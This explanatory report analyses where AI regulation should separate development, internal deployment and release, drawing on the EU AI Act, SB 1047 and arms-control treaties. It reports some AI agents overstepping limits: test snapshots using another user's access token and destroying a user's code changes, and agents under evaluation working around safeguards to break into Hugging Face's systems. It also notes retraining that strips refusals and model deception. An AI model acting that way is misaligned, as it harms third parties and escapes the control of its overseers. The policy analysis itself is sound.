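# Legal distinctions between developing and deploying dangerous AI capabilities

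## The stages of building an AI model and the acts a law can regulate

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a long list of numbers, called its weights. A company sets the weights through training, in which a program repeatedly runs text through the model and adjusts them until the outputs improve. The company buys computing power before training. Afterward it tests the model, lets its own staff use it, and in most cases then sells access or publishes the weights. Some of the most capable models of their time, which policymakers call frontier models, have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A legislator who wants to control such a capability has to choose which act the duty or ban applies to. That act is called the covered activity. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper,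 2026) observes that lawmakers have so far mostly chosen acts late in the process, when outsiders start using the product.

A company that trains a model able to attack computer networks but never sells it may or may not have done something the law regulates, depending on the law and the details. Suppose a firm trains such a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps whose total measures the size of a training run). Its staff use the model for five months to write code and run research, and one outside evaluator tests it. The firm never sells the model, gives nobody else access and never publishes the weights. This report calls it the unsold model.

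A similar case arose in 2026, when the American company Anthropic decided not to put its model Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, largely because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, even the company's own safety policy did not require that decision. Anthropic did give access to some partners that maintain important software, so Mythos Preview went one step further than the unsold model.

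### From a budget to a tested model

Before training, a developer has a budget, a design and contracts for chips or data centre time, but no model that anyone could misuse. It can still cancel the project, though it would lose some money. A law can nonetheless regulate this stage. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, would have required developers to build in the means for a full shutdown before they began training.

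Pre-training then uses most of the computation. The weights start out random. The program feeds in a stretch of text, the model computes a guess at the next word, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the real word more likely. Enough repetitions produce a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet very useful as an assistant. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, put the base model's share of all training computation above 99%. The figure is probably lower now because companies have since put more computation into the later rounds of training. During pre-training, the company also saves copies of the unfinished weights, called snapshots.

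At this point only the people running the training can access the model, and they can stop the run and delete the files. In his objection to SB 1047, Howard argues that training needs no shutdown duty of its own because weights on a disk do nothing until somebody runs them and connects the outputs to something. If the company connects the model to outside systems during training, he would count that as deployment. He is right about what the file does on its own, but his argument overlooks theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the model's whole capability.

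Post-training trains the base model further to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview toward the values in a document it calls the model's constitution. This stage yields several models, since the company also keeps a "helpful only" version, with no safeguards, for some of its tests. Outsiders may already use the model at this stage. Anthropic engages workers through data platforms to compare answers and try to provoke bad ones. The safety training is the easiest part of this stage for a company to undo, because a little more training can remove the refusals and leave the knowledge in place.

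Evaluation gives the company new knowledge about a model without changing its weights. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test it for risks of cyberattack, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and manipulation. The unsold model's one evaluator was also working at this stage. After a bad result, the company can still choose any option, including deleting the model, but it can no longer claim ignorance, so a legislator can attach a duty to that knowledge. Testing can also cause harm directly, as in 2026, when models under test broke into the real systems of outside organisations.

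### Internal deployment

A company's staff usually use a model before any paying customer sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Under this definition, internal deployment begins when staff get access, even if nobody has done much with the model yet. The definition applies to a system, meaning a model together with the prompts, tools and permissions around it.

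The word "exclusively" makes it unclear whether an unsold model still counts as internally deployed when an outside evaluator has access to it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) collects some competing definitions. Meta's covers models available only to its own personnel, so on a strict reading, a single outside login would disqualify a model. The definition from Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, allows the company to give access to a few outside experts, so the evaluator makes no difference. Giving a model to a tester probably shouldn't count as deploying it to the tester, but the drafters of a statute would have to specify this.

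Kwon and Casper draw the line between development and internal deployment at the point where a tool becomes operational. A firm is developing the tool while it is still building it, and has deployed it once the tool performs tasks and generates value inside the firm.

The model staff use can differ a good deal from the one customers get. Stix and colleagues sort the model's possible permissions into access (reading the company's code and research, and using its computing clusters), write (producing code for the next model) and execute (committing that code without waiting for a human, or directing other software agents). They acknowledged that much of this was conjecture because companies had published so little about it. Kwon and Casper, writing nine months later, treat weaker safeguards inside the firm as common practice, citing the use of helpful-only models in research.

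The period can be long. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Pistillo cites a May 2026 finding by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, that the best internal models are on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Five months is therefore at the long end, but not implausible. Use that stays internal for a model's whole life is harder to document. Stix and colleagues give one example, a code-testing model that Meta used only on its own Instagram and Facebook platforms.

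A company can switch off staff access to a model in an afternoon, but it cannot take back the code the model has already written into company systems, the research results it has produced, or the use of either in training a successor. This is why Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment. Choices that no outsider can examine determine which products exist later and how soon.

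### Outside access and weight release

Limited outside access varies in extent. According to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026), a small group of customers gets pre-production models a few days before everyone else. The Mythos Preview partners got more substantial access, under terms that restrict them to cybersecurity work. In both cases the developer keeps control of the weights, knows who its users are and can end their access.

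General external deployment makes the model available to the public. People use it through an app or through an API, an interface that lets other firms' software send the model requests. Those firms build their own products on it, so several companies may stand between the developer and the end user. The developer can still filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back answers that users have already received. From this stage on, outsiders can also see how the model behaves. Users complain, researchers test it, and competitors and journalists look for faults. Kwon and Casper stress that regulators get no such signals from internal use.

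Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer shut off access to the model. Howard, who uses "release" only for giving weights and code to someone else, explains that both are ordinary files, and that no technical measure can confine the copies to one group or stop people from retraining them. His example is Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model trained to give the government's position on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Outsiders retrained it in about 0.03% of the original training time, and their version, Dolphin, described Taiwan as a sovereign state. The same method would work on a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack.

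Howard nonetheless wants legislators to regulate deployment and not release, because he thinks harm comes only when somebody runs the weights in a working system. But after publication, whoever runs the weights may be anonymous or abroad, and the developer, the one party a regulator could easily find, has already released them. His view of internal use is closer to that of Stix and colleagues than one might expect, since he sees no safety reason to treat internal and external deployment differently.

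### Developers and deployers

The company that deploys an AI system and the system's "deployer" in law can be different parties. An engineer would say that OpenAI deploys ChatGPT, but in EU law the deployer is the bank or hospital that uses it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act's preamble uses nearly the same wording (European Commission, *Recital 13*).

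OpenAI is a provider under the Act. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. Placing on the market means making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use in the Union. A firm that has only developed a system or model is therefore not yet a provider.

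The Commission's original proposal for the Act used the term "user" instead of "deployer", and Yesiltuna (2026) traces the change to amendments in the European Parliament. One argument in the legislative record was that the AI community already used "deployer", and that "user" would conflict with other laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Yesiltuna finds this incomplete, because the GDPR never defines "user". The conflict was more likely with EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and machinery, which have their own concept of a "user". The German version of the Act uses *Betreiber* (operator) rather than the English word.

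One firm can hold both roles. Pistillo argues that a company whose staff use its own internal system could qualify as a deployer, but warns that "internal deployment", as companies and researchers use the phrase, is generally broader than the Act's definition of a deployer. For example, Stix and colleagues count a system as internally deployed when a firm gives its staff access to it, whereas an EU deployer must be using the system.

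### Stages that run at the same time

Real projects do not follow the order above. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that it deployed several snapshots for provisional internal use and evaluation "throughout late-stage training". A growing number of staff used them, widely in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and mostly for ordinary engineering rather than to test the model. A small number of outside customers also tried earlier versions. Training, evaluation and internal deployment therefore overlapped, and some outside access probably did too.

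These versions were acting on real systems. To log in to GitHub, a code-hosting site, one of them used an access token it had found and identified as another user's. Another destroyed a user's changes to code. To catch such behavior, Anthropic had an older model check roughly a tenth of the versions' actions.

Kwon and Casper trace the legal difficulty to product regulation, which assumes that development and deployment happen at different times. A rule that exempts everything "before deployment" has no single cutoff date if one snapshot is in daily use while the firm trains the next. But adjusting weights and giving engineers access to a model are still distinct acts, and a company can often say when it did each. Anthropic, for example, gave staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, and published the system card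 six weeks later. The review was the first the company had held before internal use, and was meant to ensure that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure.

Development and deployment are harder to separate by purpose than by time. An engineer who uses a new snapshot to fix a bug is also testing it, and Stix and colleagues point out that companies may discover what a model can do largely by using it. The firm with the unsold model could describe a good part of its five months of coding as evaluation, which would make it development, while a regulator could describe all of it as deployment. Research is even harder to classify, because staff who use the model to run experiments for its successor are deploying one model and developing another at the same time.

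## Should law regulate development or only release and use?

If a regulator cannot reliably tell testing from use inside a company, one option is to regulate only what people do with the product. Perault (2025) urges American legislators to do this in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. Matt Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, so he has a stake in the answer. But others reached much the same answer before him, and the argument has four premises that readers can check separately.

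One premise of the argument for regulating only release and use is that harm requires use, which was Howard's point about weights on a disk, so the law can hold the user responsible. Perault compares a model to a hammer, since the law punishes an assault with a hammer but has no separate regime for how hammers are made. Another premise is that a general capability is neutral between its uses. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, writing in TIME, observes that the same electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and he thinks it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. A third, practical premise is that anyone can see a release, while training happens out of sight. The last is that rules on development burden research and speech. Perault points to the 1990s, when Congress helped the internet grow without regulating its underlying protocols, and developers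 who used those protocols to break the law were still held responsible.

The people who hold this view want quite different laws. In a statement hosted on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Ng wants rules for particular applications, such as medical devices and self-driving cars, because we know which outcomes we want there. Perault thinks that existing law prohibits most of the harmful conduct and that prosecutors mainly need training and money.

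Howard differs from the others, although in April 2024 he too wanted legislators to regulate applications "instead of regulating the development of AI models", in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. By June he had replaced "usage" with "deployment" and "development" with "release", because the older words were less clear. Much of what he had defended as "development" was therefore the freedom to publish models. His proposed change to SB 1047 kept the bill's compute threshold (the amount of training computation above which its duties applied) but applied it to deployed systems instead of models, counting the combined computation of every model in a system. The firm with the unsold model could have new duties under Howard's approach from the day its staff started using the model, whereas it would have none under Perault's.

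### A break-in during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* places the break-in during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, so it happened in development, before anyone outside OpenAI had used the models. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

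On 26 August METR published an independent investigation of how the agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) had behaved, reasoned and worked together. The Hugging Face break-in was not the only such case that year. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a November 2026 article in The Indian Express, refers to multiple high-profile hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026.

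Whether this refutes the claim that harm requires use depends on what "use" means. Howard's version still holds, because somebody at OpenAI had run the models and connected them to other systems, which he counts as deployment even if it happens during training. Perault's version is harder to defend, because it requires a person to misuse the tool. In this case the developers had put safeguards on the models, and the models worked around them without anyone misusing them.

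Howard's version survives, but if "deployment" includes every evaluation that connects a model to something, a law on deployment covers much of what others call development. He would leave unregulated only training with the outputs disconnected and the publication of weights. His disagreement with people who want to regulate development is therefore narrower than it looks, and most of it concerns release.

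*It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026) takes the use-based side and responds to the Hugging Face case by pointing out that hacking is already illegal. It argues that the government should enforce existing laws, fill any gaps with narrow rules, and make sure that businesses can get the latest defensive tools.

He is partly right, but criminal law fits badly. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly covers people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor would have to find someone at the company with that state of mind, and engineers who built a barrier to stop the models are unlikely to have had it.

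Tort law, under which an injured party sues for damages, fits better. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care in running a dangerous test, whether or not the model was on sale. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that this duty of care already exists in the common law. But the court would have to examine how the company isolated the test, who was watching, and what they knew about the model beforehand, so a judge would be regulating development after the damage was done. Tort law also depends on a plaintiff who can prove a loss and a defendant who can pay for it, which is a reasonable assumption for a break-in at one company but a poor one for a mass-casualty event. American courts are also often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses.

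A law can focus on harm and still apply before anyone outside the developer uses a system. A legal scholar writing in Homeland Security News Wire would start from the interests that AI can damage (privacy, autonomy, equality and safety) and place duties on whichever organisations and systems threaten them. The article discusses the Hugging Face case alongside a wrongful death suit over a 14-year-old who had used a role-playing chatbot heavily, which Google and Character.ai agreed to settle in January 2026. The Hugging Face case arose from a test rather than a consumer product, but someone who starts from safety has no obvious reason to regulate only the product.

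### Theft and successor models

A company can also lose control of a model it never meant to release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes two groups of models that most writers treat as one. The paper calls a model "unreleased" if the public cannot access it, and "internally deployed" if it does privileged work inside the lab, such as AI research, evaluations or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the public can access it. A model that does such work but is not available to the public is both. Theft of unreleased models is a particular concern because it may be especially hard to assess what the most advanced ones can do, and therefore what a thief could do with them.

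A law that regulates only release does not require a company to guard model weights it does not plan to publish. A thief who uses stolen weights in a cyberattack breaks the law under either approach, but he is probably abroad and unlikely to appear in court. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that training methods can be stolen too. A foreign government that steals a powerful method can build the model itself.

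Developers also use models to build other models. Kwon and Casper argued on general grounds that internal choices shape later products, and METR provided better evidence in November 2026, in a report on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express, METR found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. This fits METR's estimate from May that the best internal models are more capable than the best public ones. Since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown at about 1.9 times the previous rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI.

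The benchmark figure deserves more weight than the figures from staff. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they were unaided, but that figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers about the tools of early 2026, the median answer was a 1.4 to 2-fold change in the value of their work, and METR doubted even that. The main finding is also limited because it covers a single company, where human researchers still control the process. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions restricted how METR could present its more detailed estimates, and that METR's team disagreed on some points. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said the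 exact amount was hard to determine.

A defender of use-based rules can fairly object that faster research is not an injury and that the law should not regulate progress as such. But McCandlish's own comment suggests that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. A regulator who first learns of each model on its release day has less time to prepare for it. I think this is a good argument for requiring companies to report on internal use, but a much weaker one for forbidding it.

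Rules on release alone might make things worse. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's new model Fable and, before lifting them on 30 June, appeared to compel OpenAI to limit access to its Sol model. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* warns that if a government regularly restricted releases this way, the few people with access to several held-back generations of models would gain great power, and everyone else would face the whole jump in capability at once.

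Companies may hold models back without any prompting. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers clearly addressed whether labs would release models that can do AI research. Half expected labs to keep such models internal and only 20% expected public deployment, though the sample is small. One participant predicted that a lab would keep its big model and sell cheaper ones trained on its outputs. If that participant is right, a regulator who examines only released products will see only the weaker models.

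### Neutral capabilities

The premise that capabilities are neutral holds for much of what models can do. Howard compares models to pen and paper, encryption and the printing press, all of which people have used to cause harm and few people would now ban. The ability to find software flaws helps thieves exploit them, but it also helps defenders patch them.

But some dangerous properties can cause harm even when no user misuses the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give deception as an example. If a model deceives people, it acquired that tendency in training. The user will generally be unable to detect it and may be the one deceived, so it makes little sense to put the legal duty on the user. The electric motor has no equivalent problem, because it cannot deceive its user.

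Ng's approach also needs an application to regulate. The Center for AI Policy objects to dividing AI among existing regulators, with airline regulators handling airline AI, for example, because misuse of a general-purpose model cuts across many uses and a system that evades control belongs to no single industry. It proposes that a central regulator sort models into tiers by capability. One can doubt that proposal and still accept the objection, since it is hard to say which sector's regulator should have supervised OpenAI's cybersecurity test.

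Neutrality counts heavily against a duty to prove a model safe. Ng says that no provider can guarantee that nobody will misuse its technology. A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes a similar point about certification before deployment, asking how a tester could predict what a system will do with a tool that does not exist yet. It proposes continuous evaluation in the real world, similar to how we regulate drivers and doctors. These are good objections, but they apply to a safety certificate at any stage, including release. They don't apply to a duty to isolate tests, guard weights or report break-ins, because a company can do all of that without predicting how its model will behave or be used.

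METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a good deal about training when a company gives them access, which counters the premise that nobody can see it. The company set the terms of that access, but the law could do so instead.

### Who carries the burden

Perault worries that startups cannot afford the lawyers that a complicated rule requires. Large companies can put dozens of people on it, so a rule on model-building may protect them from competition. How much it does so depends on the rule. SB 1047, the bill he and Howard had most reason to worry about, applied in its amended form only to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million of computation to train, which is more than most startups spend. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) also stressed that the bill had no licensing regime and did not require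 developers to get an agency's permission before training.

Rules on use can be much more burdensome than rules on development. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and many business users whenever an AI system made a decision with a "material impact" on someone's access to services or jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan read "decision" in the bill as covering small steps on the way to a larger one. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A rule on frontier developers would, by their count, affect five to ten American firms. Ball had already agreed in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter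 Hyperdimensional, that rules based on use often end up far broader in scope.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because HB 1709 dealt with discrimination and Perault, who mostly wants prosecutors to enforce existing law, would presumably have hated it. But the example shows that use-based rules can be onerous, so they are not automatically the lighter option.

Howard has a more specific complaint, which I think is stronger. A developer who must show that a model cannot cause serious harm before publishing its weights can never publish them, because anyone could retrain the model afterward. The best models would all stay with large companies. This is a real drawback, but it comes from regulating release, so it doesn't support regulating only release and use.

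### Code as speech

The constitutional objection goes back to the 1990s, when the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software and treated posting it on the internet as export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, wanted to publish its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that such code was expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The decision carries little weight as precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

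*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is the firmer authority. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It also recognised that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas. The government may therefore regulate what code does if the rule passes intermediate scrutiny, which means it must further a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The Second Circuit reasoned similarly in 2001, when it upheld an order against posting a program that decrypted DVDs.

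No appeals court seems to have decided whether weights count as speech. They look less like source code than like the machine-readable version of a program, and the *Bernstein* panel expressly left open whether that version is protected. A programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but nobody reads billions of numbers that way. Howard says, however, that researchers can fully understand a model only by studying its weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it produces as it runs), so publishing the weights does communicate something to specialists. A court could go either way. Even if it decided that weights were speech, the government could still defend a rule aimed at what the model does under *Junger*.

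Training is further from these cases, because a company that trains a model on its own machines has not yet told anyone anything. The company could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated creating information as speech, along with disseminating it. That might help against a law forbidding models that express certain views, but it would help less against a law on how to isolate a test or store the weights. Internal use is further still, because a model that changes code on a company's servers is taking an action, even if it is also expressing something. Mandatory public safety reports raise a separate question, since the Constitution also limits when the government can compel speech.

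The free-speech objection is therefore strongest against restrictions on publishing weights and weakest against rules on what happens inside the company. This is not a problem for Howard, who opposes regulating release anyway. But a legislator who hopes to avoid constitutional trouble by regulating only release and use would face the objection where it is strongest.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that meet a size test, and covering all their risky activities at every stage, rather than basing the law on a particular act such as development or release. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave the figure open, and a legislature could count only spending on computation.

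Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer resembles a bank more than a drug manufacturer. Regulators approve drugs one by one because what a manufacturer does after shipping a drug does not usually make that drug more dangerous. A bank's product can suddenly become risky if the bank's own processes fail, so American law regulates the bank. An AI developer's security, its checks on staff and the way its models interact all affect the risk, and none of these is a property of a single model.

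Unlike a rule that applies to each new model, this doesn't require anyone to decide when a model is new, which is difficult if the company retrains and recombines its models all the time. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is "training, storing, or deploying", and between those reports if it made a decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk. If the firm with the unsold model were large enough to be covered, it would have to report what it had found in the model regardless of whether it called the five months evaluation or deployment.

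A legislature still faces the question of stages when it decides what covered companies must do. The authors take no position on those duties, but the options they describe range from transparency to the kind of oversight that nuclear plants get, with licences and continuous inspection. One of their milder examples is a duty to disclose how the company monitors "high-stakes internal deployments", a term someone would have to define. A rule that permits training but forbids internal use before a safety review would need the line between development and use that the entity-based trigger avoids.

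A company might also try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about this, because courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and the split would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier firms.

They take underinclusion more seriously, and admit that they have no very good answer to it beyond large investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient. If models well behind the frontier become good enough to help someone make a biological weapon, many companies below the spending threshold could build such a model, and the law would not cover them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average on its index of capabilities. Once someone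 has published weights that good, a small firm can build on them and spend far less than $1 billion.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but call them "wholly incomplete" for problems such as market concentration and surveillance. Ball and Ramakrishnan would not really disagree, since they never meant their scheme to be the only law on AI. Their scheme also leaves a gap for the unsold model, because a firm that spent $900 million in a year could train the same model as a firm that spent $1.1 billion, use it in the same way, and have no obligations to the regulator.

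## How weapons treaties and export controls separate development from production

Arms-control negotiators also had to choose which activities to cover, and their first choice for biological weapons was close to Perault's for AI. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons, so a state could still grow anthrax and store it in bombs. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 closed that gap. It took effect in March 1975 and bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining such weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office. Negotiators working on chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and missile defences drew their lines elsewhere, and their reasons are often more useful for AI than the treaty wording.

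### Judging an activity by its purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the National Academies reprint, applies to germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes. A vaccine laboratory may therefore grow a small amount of anthrax, but a government would find it hard to justify having a tonne. The article does not define "develop", and it does not list research among the banned acts. A British draft of 1969 would have banned research aimed at making weapons, but the negotiators dropped that ban. Scientists may study how a disease spreads, but the point at which their study becomes development depends largely on its purpose.

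A state can easily lie about its purpose, and the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme into the early 1990s. The purpose test is also hard to apply when a government is honest. In 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how to defend against it. Officials disagreed about whether this was legal, since the project was protective but involved building a bomb.

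Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. "Manufacture" suggests assembling a finished bomb, and it was unclear how much a state could do before that. William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Senate hearings in July 1968 that he didn't think a general definition was possible, but that evidence that an activity was meant to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation. He said that building a single prototype would count as manufacture, as would making a component usable only in a bomb. Enriching uranium for a peaceful programme would not count as long as it was under safeguards, the international system of accounting and inspection.

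The treaty's drafters dropped the purpose test for finished devices. Some governments hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives, but the same devices could be used as weapons, so Article II bans "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. Under Article V, the states that already had nuclear weapons were to make the benefits of peaceful explosions available to other states while keeping control of the devices. This is rather similar to a company selling customers access to a model while keeping the weights.

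Applied to AI, a purpose test would cover a group that trained a model specifically to help people make nerve agents, but it would not cover most of what worries legislators. Suppose the firm with the unsold model had set out to build a model that was good at programming and got one that could also attack networks. The test would not apply, because the firm never had a harmful purpose. Foster's rule about components wouldn't help much, because a collection of software exploits is also useful for training a tool that finds and patches flaws. Like the CIA's bomb, a "helpful only" model has a protective purpose, even though it is the most dangerous version the company has.

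Rules modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would therefore judge an unfinished model by its purpose and a finished one by its capabilities, as some proposed AI treaties would. This only partly answers Ng's comparison to an electric motor. Most states gave up little by renouncing nuclear explosives, which had few peaceful uses, but they would give up more by renouncing a model that writes good code.

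### Counting grams and tonnes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, judges toxic chemicals by their purpose and by their quantity, which inspectors can measure. The chemicals count as weapons unless a state intends them for permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine, research or protection, and their types and quantities fit those purposes. The convention defines "production" as forming a chemical through a chemical reaction, so a chemist who makes one gram of sarin has produced it, even without a factory.

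The convention groups chemicals into schedules, roughly by danger and commercial use, and each schedule has its own rules. Schedule 1 includes sarin and other chemicals with little or no civilian use. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it. Above that, it needs its government's approval and may make no more than 10 kilograms a year. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total. A plant that handles thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical used to make both inks and mustard gas, has to declare its activity above one tonne a year and is subject to inspection above 10 tonnes. For phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical that the plastics industry uses in bulk, the thresholds are 30 and 200 tonnes.

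This arrangement leaves most chemists alone while letting inspectors check records against tanks and pipes. It works because the danger grows with the amount. A few grams of sarin can kill people in a room, but an army needs tonnes. By contrast, one copy of a model's weights contains the whole capability, so limiting the number of copies would do little to reduce the danger from theft. Limiting how many copies run at once would make more sense, because a thousand software agents can search for more flaws than one.

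A compute threshold measures what went into a model, while a chemical threshold measures how much dangerous material came out. A closer precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's long-range missiles. The negotiators worried that either country might build powerful radars for some innocent purpose and later use them for missile defence. The Department of State (1972) explained their solution in the letter that sent the treaty to President Nixon. They multiplied a radar's average power in watts by the area of its antenna in square metres, called the result its "potential", and set a limit of three million. An American missile-defence radar then under construction in North Dakota had the same potential. With a few exceptions, neither country could deploy an electronically steered radar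 above that limit, even for air traffic control.

A radar's power multiplied by its antenna area is a proxy for what it can do, as training FLOP is for a model, and neither rule requires proof of bad intent. But engineers understood well what radars could do, and the radar limit applied to deployment rather than construction. The abilities of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP depend on the data and methods of the day, so the same amount of compute will produce a more capable model in a few years.

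### Starting the ban where a test can be seen

Article V of the ABM Treaty prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on land vehicles. They could develop and test fixed land-based defences at agreed ranges, with no more than 15 launchers each. The American ranges were White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. Either country could build and test a fixed laser that shot down missiles, but could not deploy it without a further agreement. This restriction is the clearest precedent for a law that permits development and forbids deployment.

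Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, explained in the 1972 Senate hearings that the ban on developing mobile systems did not cover laboratory work. He said it applied once someone took a prototype or "breadboard model", a rough assembly of the working parts, out for field testing. The line was drawn there because neither country could check what happened inside the other's laboratories. The treaty relied on national technical means, chiefly satellites, which each side had promised not to obstruct. Smith added that the Soviet delegation understood "development" in the same way.

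In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, but this one was deep inland. Soviet officials claimed it was for tracking objects in space, which would have been legal, but its position and direction suggested otherwise. In 1989 they admitted that it broke the treaty. The Americans had years of warning because the radar was enormous and slow to build.

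If Smith's line is applied literally to AI, training and closed tests count as laboratory work, and field testing begins when a company connects the model to real systems or users. By that standard, the early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's staff used during training were already in the field, and the unsold model entered the field when it first changed the company's working code. The Hugging Face break-in began in the laboratory and reached the field without any human deciding that it should.

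Smith chose field testing because outsiders could see it. A legislator who followed the same reasoning for AI would instead start the ban at external deployment, when outsiders first see the model. Satellites can't see an engineer give a model permission to edit code, and a data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a model or answering customers. Alternatively, the legislator could require reports or inspections so that outsiders can see more. The superpowers did not have this option for each other's laboratories in 1972, but a government has it for companies on its own territory.

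Timing is a bigger problem for the analogy. A missile defence that has passed its first field test still needs years of construction before it protects anything, which gives the other country time to object. A model is already complete when it passes its first test on real systems, so a rule that takes effect at that test could stop further use but would give little warning.

### The dispute over the ABM Treaty

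A public dispute over the treaty's meaning began in October 1985, when Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that it allowed the development and testing of defences based on "new physical concepts", such as lasers. That reading would have greatly loosened the limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield partly in space. Eight days later Secretary of State George Shultz called the new interpretation "fully justified" but said that the administration would keep to the old one.

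*The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) shows that the two sides agreed on most of the treaty but disagreed about one combination of technology and location.

| Type of missile defence | Develop and test | Deploy |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 technology, fixed on land | Allowed at test ranges | Allowed within strict limits |
| New technology, fixed on land | Allowed at test ranges | Banned without further agreement |
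| 1972 technology, mobile or in space | Banned | Banned |
| New technology, mobile or in space | Banned on the strict reading, allowed on the broad one | Banned |

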